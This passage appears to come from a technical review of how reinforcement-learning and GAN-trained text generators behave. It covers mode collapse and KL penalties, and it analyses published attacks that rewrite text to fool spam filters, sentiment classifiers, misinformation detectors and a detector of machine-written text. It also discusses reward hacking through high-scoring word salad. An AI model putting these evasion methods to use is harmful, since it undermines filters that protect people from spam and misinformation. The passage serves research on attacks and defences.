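The score of a text therefore falls as the generator writes it more often. Take a language with only two sentences, A and B, which people use equally often. A fully trained discriminator would give these scores:

| Generator's output | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% A, 90% B | 0.83 | 0.36 |

In the first row, the reward correctly pushes the generator towards B. But if the discriminator then stops learning, the generator gets the highest reward by writing B every time. When the discriminator resumes training, B's score drops to 0.33 and A's rises to 1, so the reward pushes the generator all the way back towards A.

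Retraining the classifier can penalise mode collapse and some kinds of reward hacking. A fixed spam filter keeps rewarding a list of innocent-looking words however often the generator produces it, while a discriminator trained alongside the generator would soon learn to recognise it. The disadvantage is that the generator no longer has a fixed reward to maximise.

### Why two learners may circle

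A game with two numbers shows how this can go wrong even without noise. One player controls x and tries to make the product xy small. The other controls y and tries to make it large. At x = 0 and y = 0, neither can gain by moving alone, so this is the equilibrium. If both players follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, each step changes

x to x − 0.1y, and y to y + 0.1x.

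The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01 (x² + y²),

so the distance itself grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, at every step. After 100 steps it is 1.64 times as large. The players also turn around the equilibrium by about 5.7 degrees per step and complete a lap every 63 steps. Each of them improves its own position according to the current gradient, yet together they spiral outwards. If y stayed fixed at 1, x would simply fall by 0.1 at every step.

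Small changes to the game alter the result. With a step size of 0.01, the players need 1,000 steps to circle as far, and the distance grows by only 5%. If they take turns, so that y responds to the new value of x, they circle indefinitely without drifting outwards. If each player also incurs a small penalty for large values (0.05x² for one and 0.05y² for the other), the distance shrinks to 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps.

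The game leaves out most of what makes text difficult. Its players use exact gradients, whereas a text generator has to estimate its gradient from a few samples. Text GANs also have millions of parameters and usually start from pretrained weights. They usually train the two networks alternately, so the version of the game in which the players take turns is the closer match. The game shows that two learners can fail to settle even when neither makes a mistake, but it can't show that this is why a particular text GAN failed.

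### The first reports of breakdown

The dialogue system of Li and colleagues failed differently. Their generator had already learned to predict replies in film subtitles, but when they then trained it only on the discriminator's rewards, its perplexity rose sharply after a few hours. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text, and is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. The failure occurred whether the reward was for the whole reply or for each token, so finer credit assignment did not prevent it.

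Li and colleagues attribute the breakdown to a loss of the reward signal. The generator gets worse by chance for a few batches, and the discriminator becomes extremely good at recognising its output, so every reply scores badly. The low rewards indicate that the replies are poor, but the generator has almost no chance of finding a good one by random sampling. In circling, by contrast, the reward still gives a useful direction for improvement, but that direction keeps changing.

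Their remedy was teacher forcing, or training the generator directly on human replies. After each update based on a sampled reply, the program makes another based on the human reply to the same input, with a reward of 1. The gradient for this second update is ∇log π(y|x), where y is the human reply, the same as in ordinary language-model training. The generator therefore has an example of a good reply to learn from even when the discriminator rejects everything the generator writes. In a variant, the discriminator scores the human reply too, and the program uses the reply only if that score exceeds the baseline.

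An attacker can use only part of this remedy. Human paraphrases could keep a generator fluent, but an attacker has no existing set of rewrites that fool the target classifier.

Yu and colleagues tested directly how the balance between the two networks affects stability. They used artificial data, 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens from a randomly initialised network. Because they had that network, they could calculate exactly how plausible each generated sequence was. They compared four update schedules:

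| Schedule | What happened |
|---|---|
| Many generator updates for each discriminator update | Fast progress at first, then an increasingly misleading reward |
| More discriminator training on each set of generated texts | Less instability |
| Discriminator update after every generator epoch | Stable learning |
| Several new sets of generated texts for each discriminator update | Stable learning and better overall results |

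The first schedule resembles the two-sentence example, in which the generator keeps optimising against outdated scores. A discriminator can also be too strong for the generator. When Yu and colleagues pretrained the generator for only 20 epochs, far short of the roughly 150 that ordinary training took to level off, it improved slowly and unstably. Its text was almost random, so the discriminator scored nearly all of it as fake with high confidence, and the rewards were uniformly low. Pretraining the generator until some of its texts receive higher scores from the discriminator can prevent this.

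The same experiments included a generator trained with a fixed reward, based on how much its sequences overlapped with the training data. On a measure where lower is better, ordinary training scored 9.04, the fixed reward 8.95 and the GAN 8.74. The changing reward therefore worked better here, probably because the discriminator measured plausibility better than a simple count of overlapping tokens did.

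### Fifty runs without a collapse

*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that a text GAN can train reliably. Its system, ScratchGAN, used no pretraining apart from pretrained word embeddings. The researchers trained it on news sentences with 50 different random seeds, and no run diverged or collapsed.

They scored each run by the distance between numerical representations of generated and real sentences, where lower is better. The average over the 50 seeds was 0.018, with a standard deviation of only 0.0008. A system similar to Yu and colleagues', also without pretraining, scored 0.084.

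De Masson d'Autume and colleagues credit three features. The discriminator scores the text after every token, so the generator receives some guidance even when the full sentence is obviously fake. Regularisation keeps the discriminator from memorising the real sentences. Large batches, of 512 texts for the news data, made the biggest difference when the researchers added the features one at a time. An update from a batch of 512 has about one-seventh the sampling noise of an update from Wong's batches of 10.

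The system also had no penalty for drifting from a starting model, and its baseline was a moving average of rewards, like Wong's. In the best configuration for news, however, each update gave the latest batch a weight of 92%, so the average adapted almost at once, whereas Wong's gave the latest reward a weight of 1%. The researchers also report good results across a wide range of settings, including slow baselines, so a slow baseline is unlikely to ruin training by itself when batches are this large.

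All 50 runs used the best configuration from an extensive search. Most of the alternatives the team tried had failed or brought no significant gain, and the wider test of settings used only batch sizes of 512 or more. The team also saved the generator every 1,000 steps and kept the version with the best score, which would hide a moderate decline late in a run. The result shows that stable configurations exist for text GANs, but it doesn't show that they are easy to find.

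One of the failed alternatives was five discriminator updates for each generator update, the ratio that Li and colleagues had used. ScratchGAN made one update of each. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that more discriminator training helps, because the number of updates is a poor measure of the balance between the two. On the news data, ScratchGAN's discriminator had a learning rate almost 100 times that of its generator, so it could already learn much faster with one update each.

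### Changing how the generator samples

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) attributed the instability to sampling. Text GANs normally sample each token from the generator's own probabilities, at a temperature of 1, so a long text will almost certainly contain some very unlikely tokens. The discriminator then learns to detect those tokens and becomes a poor judge of the generator's more typical output.

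They demonstrated this on news summaries from one fixed generator. They trained separate discriminators on different samples of its output and recorded the average probability that each gave to a text being human:

| Discriminator trained on | Human text | Greedy output | Ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary samples | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Both, plus random tokens | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

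A discriminator trained on ordinary samples rated greedy output almost as highly as human writing. A generator rewarded by this discriminator could raise its score just by becoming more predictable. Training the discriminator on all kinds of output made its judgements more even, but also made it less sure about human text.

Scialom and colleagues instead sampled at a low temperature, which keeps the samples close to the generator's most probable texts, and trained the discriminator on the same samples. Sampling from this distribution, q, would normally bias the REINFORCE gradient, so they multiplied each update by π(x)/q(x), the text's probability under the generator divided by its probability under q. On average, q cancels, leaving the correct gradient. They capped this weight at 5 and added a correction term, because occasional large weights would make the updates noisy again.

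The table below gives their results for a small pretrained model, as BLEU scores against human-written questions and summaries. Nucleus sampling, in the last row, excludes the least likely tokens at each step.

| Training | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 19.65 | 15.94 |
| GAN, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 13.23 |
| GAN, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 16.04 |
| GAN, temperature 0.2 mixed with nucleus sampling | 20.55 | 16.86 |

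The GAN made the pretrained model worse with ordinary sampling but improved it slightly with cautious sampling, and the standard deviation over ten independent runs was below 0.09 BLEU. The reward in these runs was 1 if the discriminator classified the text as human and 0 otherwise, so here too a coarse reward was enough.

The experiments also showed a hint of circling. The discriminators were somewhat worse at recognising text from the generator one epoch earlier, which suggests that they forget old mistakes and that the generator could return to them. To prevent this, Scialom and colleagues replaced 1% of the discriminator's training examples with older generated texts. Without these older texts, scores fell only from 20.55 to 20.52 on questions and from 16.86 to 16.72 on summaries, so circling was probably not the main problem in this system.

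Low-temperature sampling suits a GAN because the goal is typical text, but an attacker often needs unusual text. At a temperature of 0.2, a token that is 10 times less likely than the most likely one becomes 100,000 times less likely, so the generator would almost never produce the unusual word that fools a classifier.

### Less noisy gradient estimates

Noise in the gradient is another possible cause of instability. *ReGAN* (Balagopalan, Ravaut and colleagues, 2018) tried to reduce it with two newer estimators, REBAR and RELAX, which it compared with REINFORCE. Both subtract a prediction of the reward that depends on the sampled text. This alone would bias the gradient, so they add a term that removes the bias. Computing that term requires gradients through the discriminator on a smoothed version of the text. These are available to someone training a GAN, but an attacker facing a closed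 classifier can't calculate them this way.

The test data were strings such as "x+x" that alternate between the letter x and an arithmetic operator. On three-symbol strings, RELAX had the least noise, converged faster and gave better results. On 15-symbol strings it did slightly worse than REINFORCE, and the researchers call the results inconclusive. Even the longer strings are far shorter and simpler than real sentences, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a better estimator alone to stabilise a text GAN.

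None of the three estimators, including plain REINFORCE, produced mode collapse. The researchers judged this partly from symbol frequencies, which are weak evidence for the longer strings because a single repeated string could have nearly the right frequencies. They also inspected samples, which varied. No estimator learned anything without pretraining, but one epoch of it was enough for the short strings and three for the long ones.

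### Stable training, but worse text

A GAN can train stably and still produce poor text. One of ScratchGAN's randomly selected news sentences ends "our job quickly learn the shape and get on that way". ScratchGAN's perplexity on real news was 154, compared with 42 for a similar network trained by ordinary likelihood training, which raises the probability of each human text. Perplexity favours the second network because likelihood training minimises it. ScratchGAN did slightly better on the distance between representations of real and generated sentences, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues conclude that it gives up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency.

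Earlier text GANs had no such compensating advantage. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues cite several evaluations that found text GANs did not improve on ordinary training, including *Language GANs Falling Short* by Caccia and colleagues. According to that paper, the best GANs tended to stay close to the pretrained model they started from. Low learning rates and short GAN training helped keep them there, so some systems may have appeared stable because they hardly changed.

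Caccia and colleagues also proposed and used a fairer comparison, which measures the quality and variety of each model's text over a range of sampling temperatures. Lowering the temperature of any language model makes its text better but less varied. A GAN that has lost variety can therefore look better than an ordinary model at temperature 1, even if the ordinary model would match it at a lower temperature. Scialom and colleagues used the same test in 2020 and reported the first GAN to beat ordinary training over the entire range.

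The advantage remained small with a larger pretrained model, BART. GAN training raised its score for writing questions from 22.68 to 23.05. Three judges rated the GAN-trained model's questions more fluent (4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.80) but slightly less answerable (4.01, compared with 4.11).

There is also a theoretical reason to expect modest gains. If the reward for each text were h/g, its probability in human writing divided by its probability under the generator, the average REINFORCE update would be

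Σ g (h/g) ∇log g = Σ h ∇log g,

which is exactly the gradient of ordinary training. A perfect discriminator reveals this ratio, because D/(1 − D) = h/g. With that reward, a GAN would follow the same average gradient as ordinary training, but with more noise. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suggest that a learned discriminator can still help by generalising to plausible texts that are missing from the training data.

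For an attacker, this comparison matters less, because imitating human text is only part of the task.

### Attacks that use a GAN without policy gradients

An attacker can also use a GAN to learn what natural sentences look like, and then search for adversarial examples among them. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, did this against a fixed classifier that returned only labels.

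They first trained an autoencoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and back, and then a GAN that produces realistic lists. Since the numbers are continuous, gradients can pass from the discriminator to the generator, and training doesn't need REINFORCE. Another network, the inverter, takes a sentence and finds a list of 100 numbers, called z, from which the generator would produce something close to that sentence.

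The attack makes random changes to z, turns each result back into a sentence and sends it to the classifier. It begins with tiny changes and widens the range by 0.01 after every 100 attempts until the classifier's label flips. It then keeps the successful sentence whose z is closest to the original.

One target classifier predicted whether a second sentence follows from or contradicts a first. Given "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", it correctly labelled "The man is walking his dog" a contradiction. After the attack changed the second sentence to "The person is walking a dog", the classifier labelled it as following from the first. To fool a more accurate classifier, the attack had to make a much larger change, to "A man is winning a race".

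In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses to each question, people judged 86% of the adversarial sentences for the less accurate classifier grammatical and 81% similar to the original. For the more accurate classifier, the figures were 78% and 58%. The basic search would take about 14 rounds, or 1,400 queries, to reach a change of 0.14, the average that fooled the less accurate classifier. Zhao and colleagues describe a coarse-to-fine search that was about four times faster.

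In this approach, the GAN finishes training before the attack begins, so the classifier's answers can't destabilise it. GAN training can still collapse, and the researchers had to balance the capacities of the generator, discriminator and inverter carefully to prevent this.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) trains a generator to write new reviews with a chosen sentiment, without starting from an existing text. The generator earns a reward when a frozen sentiment classifier mislabels a review, while a separate discriminator for each sentiment learns to tell generated reviews from real ones. The discriminators replace the fixed meaning and grammar tests used elsewhere, but can adapt when the generator learns to fool them. The attack replaces the choice of each word with a smooth approximation and passes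 gradients through the classifier, so it needs white-box access.

### A classifier and its attacker that improve together

The two networks can also train together as a defence. In *LexicalAT* (2019), Xu, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a generator to attack a sentiment classifier, and trained the classifier on the generator's text. Researchers have since applied this scheme to pairs of large language models.

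The generator edits existing reviews. For each word, it chooses whether to keep the word or replace it with a synonym, a more general term, a more specific term or a related term of the same kind. A program looks up the replacement in WordNet, a large database of word meanings. In one example, "one of the biggest disappointments of the year" became "one of the biggest boredom of the period", and the classifier's output changed from negative to positive.

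The reward is the fall in the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the true label, minus the average reward as a baseline. Because of the logarithm, a drop of a given size counts for more when it starts from a lower confidence. A drop from 0.92 to 0.60 adds 0.43 to the reward, while a further drop of the same size, to 0.28, adds 0.76.

The classifier first trains on ordinary reviews until it converges. The generator then trains for three epochs against this fixed classifier. After that, the program alternates between them, updating the generator on its reward and the classifier on the altered review with its original label. Each time, it also updates the classifier on the unaltered review, to keep the classifier accurate on normal reviews. Xu and colleagues call this step teacher forcing, but it protects the classifier here, not the generator as in the dialogue system.

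The trained classifiers were more accurate on ordinary reviews in all 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, by between 0.11 and 1.45 percentage points. The smallest gain is about one more review classified correctly in a test set of 1,089, and BERT's gain of 0.43 points on another dataset is about eight more in 1,821. The improvement across all 12 combinations is better evidence than any single gain. Accuracy on ordinary reviews doesn't measure how well a classifier resists attack.

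Random synonym replacement, by comparison, brought little or no improvement, which the researchers take as evidence that the learned attack matters. But the figures for random replacement come from another team's experiments, and that method used only synonyms, so the learned attack's wider choice of replacements could also explain the difference.

Several features make this contest easier to keep stable than a text GAN. The generator can't lose its fluency altogether, since it only selects replacements for existing words. The classifier's task is fixed, because the correct sentiment of a real review doesn't depend on what the generator does. If the classifier learns to resist every replacement, the generator stops receiving rewards, as happened in the dialogue system, but here that would mean the defence had worked. The main danger is that a replacement changes the true sentiment. The reward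 doesn't check whether the meaning is preserved, so the generator would be rewarded for such a change and the classifier would learn the wrong label. Xu and colleagues suggest dropping any type of replacement that carries a high risk of this in a particular dataset.

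## Pretrained models, drift penalties and the runs that did train

After 2017, several teams trained generators against fixed classifiers and got usable results. They started from a model that could already write acceptable rewrites, whereas Wong had started from one that copied emails. Some also penalised drift from the starting model, chose a better baseline or trained only a small part of the network. Most teams made several of these changes at once, so it is rarely possible to tell which ones led to a good result.

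### An early success without a drift penalty

Vijayaraghavan and Roy first trained their generator on 5 million paraphrase pairs, to which they added random misspellings. They then trained it with reinforcement learning to attack two convolutional networks, which classify a text by detecting short patterns in it. One network classified IMDB film reviews by sentiment, and the other classified news articles by topic.

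On the film reviews, the generator trained with reinforcement learning cut the classifier's accuracy from 89.95% to 18.5%, a relative fall of 79.43%. The same pretrained generator without reinforcement learning cut it to about 55.7%, a relative fall of 38.05%. On the news articles, the relative falls were 72.16% with reinforcement learning and 33.58% without it. DeepWordBug, a search method that misspells important words, achieved 68.73% on the reviews and 65.80% on the news articles, so the trained generator's lead over search was much smaller than its lead over the pretrained generator.

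Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain. The full system also learned to imitate the classifier's predictions, which helped it find the words that mattered most, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the comparison model had this training. This training probably explains only a small part of the gain. When Vijayaraghavan and Roy removed the component that passes what it learned to the text-writing part of the network, the fall in accuracy on film reviews shrank only from 79.43% to 71.45%.

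Their system trained without a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, so the penalty isn't essential. But they did replace Adam with plain gradient descent for the reinforcement learning stage, and Adam may have made Wong's generator drift. They published no training curves and don't say how many seeds they ran, so their results show that training can work but not how often it does.

### How a KL penalty changes the best policy

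Without a drift penalty, the policy that earns the highest average reward always writes the highest-scoring text for each input. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that plain reward maximisation inevitably leads to it.

A KL penalty changes what training maximises. Let π₀ be the starting model. The program now tries to maximise

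E[r(x, x′)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log π(x′|x) − log π₀(x′|x) over texts that the policy writes. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the price of divergence. In practice, the program keeps an unchanged copy of the starting model, computes both log-probabilities for each sampled text, and subtracts β times their difference from the reward. This takes extra memory and computation but no extra queries to the classifier.

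The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, which *SuperHF* (2023) gives as

π\*(x′|x) = π₀(x′|x) exp(r(x, x′)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each text keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) derives the case β = 1, and the general case works the same way. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

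β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The policy doesn't affect the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum occurs when π equals π\*.

Suppose a generator can write three texts for some input. It starts with a probability of 0.899 for a harmless paraphrase, 0.1 for a genuine adversarial example and 0.001 for word salad, which the reward formula wrongly scores highest. The last three columns show the best policy for three values of β.

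| Text | Starting probability | Reward | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.899 | 0 | 82.6% | 60.1% | 3.6% |
| Genuine adversarial example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 16.7% | 30.0% | 8.1% |
| Word salad | 0.001 | 1 | 0.7% | 9.9% | 88.3% |

At β = 0.1, the word salad's factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, which raises its weight from 0.001 to 22. The genuine example's weight is 0.1 × exp(3) ≈ 2.0, and the paraphrase's stays at 0.899. The word salad therefore has 88% of the total weight (22.0 of 24.9). At β = 0.5, its factor is exp(2) ≈ 7.4, and its share is under 1%.

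Training would stop there because every text now has the same penalised reward as the average, which makes the average update zero. At β = 0.1, the word salad's probability has risen 883-fold, so its penalty is 0.1 × log 883 ≈ 0.68 and its net reward is 0.32. The paraphrase has become 25 times less likely, which adds a bonus of 0.32 to its reward of zero. The genuine example's net reward is also 0.32.

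No value of β makes the genuine example the most likely text, because it is more likely than the paraphrase only when β is below about 0.137 and more likely than the word salad only when β is above about 0.152. Its share of the probability peaks at about 32%. A drift penalty can limit the damage from a faulty reward but can't correct it. The penalty also can't distinguish a word salad from a rare but excellent attack, because it depends only on how likely the starting model was to write the text.

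With a penalty of this kind, producing Wong's rows of brackets would not have been the best policy. Her reward ran from 0 to 1, so at β = 0.1 the best policy could raise a text's probability by at most a factor of 22,000 relative to a text with no reward. A model trained to copy email almost certainly gave a row of more than twenty closing brackets a starting probability far too low for that factor to offset. Noisy updates could still have moved the generator away from the best policy, so her runs might have failed even with the penalty.

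### Why β alone doesn't show how strict a penalty is

Roth and colleagues set β to 0.4, and Kassem and Saad set it to 0.2. Roth and colleagues' penalty is much looser despite the larger β, because the two systems use different reward scales and measure drift differently.

Roth and colleagues gave rewards of up to 10 and divided the log-probabilities by the length of the text. The penalty cancels the full reward only when the average difference in log-probability reaches 10/0.4 = 25 per token. Each token would have to become about 70 billion times more likely than it was at the start, which is possible only if the starting model almost never wrote it. The penalty therefore hardly restrains texts that earn the full reward, but it matters more for those with very small rewards. For a faithful rewrite with a reward of 0.07, for example, the penalty cancels the reward once the tokens have become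 about 19% more likely on average.

Their printed formula is also odd because it defines the penalty as an average over all inputs and rewrites. Taken literally, it would subtract the same amount from every text's reward, so the penalty would act like a baseline and not affect the average update. They presumably calculated the penalty separately for each text.

In Kassem and Saad's system, the reward can't exceed 1, and they didn't divide the penalty by length. If the program adds up the penalty over the whole text and gives the reward once, as is usual, the best policy can raise a text's probability by at most a factor of exp(5), or about 150, relative to a text with no reward. A copy of the input earns about 0.5 for preserving the meaning, so a perfect adversarial paraphrase can gain at most a factor of exp(2.5), or about 12, over a copy.

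An overly strict penalty can prevent the generator from learning the attack. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a language model trained with GRPO to evade a detector of machine-written text. The researchers varied the penalty and compared full training with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the evasion rate was 80.3% without a penalty, 9.1% at β = 0.05 and 0% at β = 0.10. The penalised runs were more stable by the usual signs, with more varied token choices and steadier text lengths, but the model barely moved from its starting point and learned almost nothing about evading the detector.

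With full training, the model could adapt under a small penalty, which also kept it from degenerating. The effect of β therefore depends on how many parameters are trainable. The task also removes one of the usual difficulties, because anything the generator writes is still machine-written, so the true label can't change.

According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding an explicit KL penalty when training on human preferences often makes little difference compared with stopping the run once the policy has drifted a set distance. At the same distance, the penalty gave a higher score on the trained reward but no improvement in true quality. The paper adds that PPO already limits drift at each step. However, PPO limits drift from the previous version of the policy, so many small steps can still lead far from the starting model.

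### Large gains and wide variation between seeds

Roth and colleagues started from T5, a pretrained language model that another developer had fine-tuned to paraphrase. They used REINFORCE with a KL penalty, a separate baseline for each input and a gated reward. The training sets were small, with 2,972 film reviews and 1,370 sentences of financial news.

For each test text, the generator wrote 48 candidates. The attack counted as successful if at least one passed all the constraints and fooled the classifier. The researchers compared four ways of producing the candidates: random sampling, beam search (which extends the most probable partial texts at each step), and two versions of beam search that encourage low or high variety. The table gives the success rates for the untrained paraphraser and for generators trained at two sampling temperatures.

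| Texts and generator | Random sampling | Beam search | Low-variety beam search | High-variety beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, untrained | 30.6% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 24.5% |
| Reviews, trained at 0.85 | 41.8% | 85.5% | 43.2% | 66.0% |
| Reviews, trained at 1.15 | 46.8% | 85.5% | 57.7% | 37.3% |
| News, untrained | 20.8% | 11.3% | 13.2% | 21.4% |
| News, trained at 0.85 | 72.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 76.1% |
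| News, trained at 1.15 | 83.6% | 88.1% | 79.9% | 77.4% |

Training raised the success rate in all 16 settings, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. Its table gives best results of 85.5% for reviews and 88.1% for news, while the text gives 61.9% and 82.0%. The lower figures don't appear in the table, and the paper doesn't explain them. They may be averages over seeds or remnants of an earlier draft. Even these figures are far above the best untrained results of 30.6% for reviews and 21.4% for news.

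Each figure for a trained model comes from the best of three runs with different seeds, chosen by success on separate validation texts. Roth and colleagues report substantial variation between seeds. When they compared the variety and fluency of the outputs, they kept only the two most successful of the six runs for each method of generating candidates, to exclude models that had "failed to train properly". They don't say how many had failed.

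Choosing the best run is reasonable for an attacker, who needs only one good generator, but it hides most failures. If each run had a one-in-three chance of failing completely, all three runs in a setting would fail only about 4% of the time, and a table with 16 settings would show fewer than one failure on average. Selection also inflates the success rates. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the best of three runs would average about 13 points above the typical run.

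Two other choices could hide instability. Some runs exhausted the graphics card's memory, most likely because the generator had written unusually long texts, and the researchers reran them with other seeds. A generator that suddenly writes very long texts may be breaking down, so the reruns may have replaced some failed runs. The program also stopped training once validation success fell below its running median, so a later collapse would not appear in the results.

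A further experiment gives much better evidence of stability. Roth and colleagues used their best settings to attack two classifiers that sort questions by the kind of answer they need, and this time they averaged the results over three seeds.

| Target classifier | Untrained paraphraser | Trained generator, average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.2% | 95.8% |
| DistilBERT | 47.4% | 97.9% |

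The three runs had an average success rate of 95.8%, and none could exceed 100%, so the worst reached at least 87.4%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 93.7% for the other classifier. None of these six runs failed, although replacing seeds or stopping early could have helped here as well. The task was also easier, since the untrained paraphraser already succeeded on more than 40% of the questions.

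The success rates overstate the number of genuine adversarial examples, since only 59% of the sampled successes kept their true label in the human check described earlier. The strongest search attack under the same constraints did no better, at 50%. The untrained paraphraser's perfect score covers only 18 of the 41 sentences, because it produced no successful attack on the other 23. Those 23 were probably harder to attack, so the comparison is unfair to the trained generator. The 59% is a share of sampled outputs, and the best generator averaged 27.6 successes out of 48 candidates per sentence, so many sentences may have had at least one genuine adversarial example even if other candidates changed the label.

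### PPO and a generator that never learned

Kassem and Saad used a larger paraphraser and a different training algorithm. They collected 560,550 paraphrase pairs and kept the 96,073 that preserved the meaning while changing the words and their order most. They trained FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that follows instructions, on these pairs, then continued training with a variant of PPO. This variant regularly updates a list of plausible tokens and prevents the policy from choosing any others, which excludes many of the worst outputs before the reward applies.

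They attacked five classifiers on each of five datasets. Averaged over datasets, the BERT-base classifier correctly labelled 34.8% of the texts from the paraphraser trained with reinforcement learning and 64.4% of the texts from the same paraphraser without that training. The gap was at least 23 percentage points for all five classifiers. Without reinforcement learning, the paraphraser gave no usable output on some datasets, so the two averages may cover different texts.

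Kassem and Saad report one "generator collapse", in an attack on BERT-base trained to detect hate speech, meaning that the generator never learned an effective attack and its reward stayed low. Wong also uses the word "collapse", but for a generator that lost an ability it had started with. Rare rewards alone could explain the failure Kassem and Saad report. They also give no results for BERT-large on the same dataset and don't say why.

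Even successful training produced few usable texts. The generator rewrote every training text, and the researchers discarded rewrites with a mutual implication score below 50%. On average, this left 359 samples from 6,920 film reviews and 135 from 7,071 hate-speech texts.

The researchers trained for 30 epochs because this gave the highest reward, and found that the Lion optimiser converged better than Adam. They publish no training curves and don't report repeated runs of the generator. The one failure they report therefore can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the other combinations may have succeeded on the first attempt or only after several.

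### Training half a per cent of the parameters

Chen and colleagues restricted the generator far more. Their attacker is a copy of BERT with 109.5 million parameters, but they trained only about 0.6 million of them, in the layer that turns BERT's internal representation into token suggestions. They used neither a baseline nor a KL penalty. During training, the attacker changed only three tokens per text, which left little room for the text to degenerate.

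The attack reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about 2% or less within 20 queries per text, but the search with untrained BERT already produced most of that drop. Training removed roughly two-thirds of the few correct answers that remained. It also kept the altered texts closer to the originals, raising their similarity scores on the three test sets from 0.60, 0.58 and 0.63 to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.73, where 1 means identical.

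These results are weak evidence about whether training was stable. During an attack, the search tries the attacker's 40 most probable tokens for each position and keeps whichever work best. If training had collapsed so that the attacker's top 40 tokens were the same for every text, the search could still pick the most damaging of them, and the attack might still succeed.

Chen and colleagues report standard errors of 0.28 to 0.54 percentage points, calculated from ten subsets of the data. These errors show how much the result depends on which texts are in the test, not how much it would change if training were repeated with another seed. The researchers chose the final attacker by its performance on validation data, and they show accuracy during training only for attacks on chatbots, not classifiers. They found that the attack on classifiers worked across many training settings, which suggests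 that it isn't fragile, but the paper doesn't give those results.

### The queries spent on training

Attack papers usually count only the queries that a finished generator needs for each new text. By this count, Roth and colleagues' best generator succeeded on 85.5% of film reviews with 48 queries each, while TextFooler's search succeeded on 67.7% with 52. The search with the success rate closest to the generator's, 86.9%, needed 512 queries.

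Training used far more queries. After every epoch, the generator wrote 48 candidates for each of the 2,972 training reviews and 367 validation reviews, or 160,272 texts. Adding one sample per training review gives up to about 163,000 queries per epoch, though the program could have used fewer by skipping texts that failed another constraint. The search that needed 512 queries per text would have used about 184,000 on the test set of 359 reviews, slightly more than one epoch of training.

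The generator uses 464 fewer queries per text than that search. Training for 20 epochs would take about 3.3 million queries, so the attacker would have to attack about 7,000 texts to break even on total queries. Training could run for up to 100 epochs. Choosing the best of three seeds triples the number of training queries, and comparing temperatures and ways of producing candidates added more runs.

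The other studies leave out training queries too. Kassem and Saad's 30 epochs on 6,920 film reviews imply about 208,000 queries for each classifier. Vijayaraghavan and Roy needed two queries per text for each update, one for the sampled text and one for the greedy text that served as the baseline, but they don't report the number of updates. Chen and colleagues argue that training queries are not a serious concern because they train against cheap models running offline. That holds for an attacker who has a copy of the classifier, but one who can reach it only through a paid service has to pay for each training query.

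This cost has led some researchers to avoid reinforcement learning altogether. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) instead attacks misinformation detectors with two language models that repeatedly rewrite a claim. The paper argues that reinforcement learning would be too expensive because every iteration queries the detector, and commercial services limit and charge for queries. It also objects that some reinforcement learning methods need examples of successful attacks to learn from, but REINFORCE and PPO don't. Its objection that these methods rely on frequent, informative rewards is sounder, because a generator that almost never succeeds learns very slowly.

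### Which change made the difference

The table compares the design of the 2017 experiment with those of the later ones.

| System | Starting model | KL penalty | Baseline | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong | Copies email | No | Slow running average | Every run collapsed |
| Vijayaraghavan and Roy | Paraphrases and misspells | No | Reward of the greedy text | Not reported |
| Roth and colleagues | Paraphrases | Yes, but loose | Average for each input | Wide variation, some failures |
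| Kassem and Saad | Paraphrases | Yes | PPO's estimate of expected reward | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Suggests replacement words | No | None | Not reported |

The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the difference, because two of the four later systems worked without one, and some of Roth and colleagues' runs failed despite having one. A better baseline probably helps, but Chen and colleagues improved their attacker without any baseline. Training fewer parameters isn't necessary either. When Roth and colleagues froze some layers of their model, performance tended to drop.

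All four later systems started from a model that could already produce plausible changes, some of which fooled the classifier. Against the BERT question classifier, the paraphraser averaged 1.9 successes among 48 candidates, or about 4%, before reinforcement learning. At that rate, a batch of 32 contains at least one success about 73% of the time. By contrast, none of the rewrites that Wong sampled in her main trial got a spam message past the filter. The starting model is the most likely reason that the later runs trained, because some of its outputs earn useful rewards from the first update.

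The comparison doesn't prove this, because the classifiers differed as well. Wong's filter was often almost certain that a message was spam, so small improvements earned almost no reward, and a good paraphraser might have struggled against it too. Stable training also doesn't require a pretrained generator, since ScratchGAN trained reliably without one by using large batches and a discriminator that scored every token. To separate the explanations, someone would have to train the same generator from both kinds of starting model against the same classifier, with and without a drift penalty, and report every seed.

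## Loss of variety when language models are trained to attack language models

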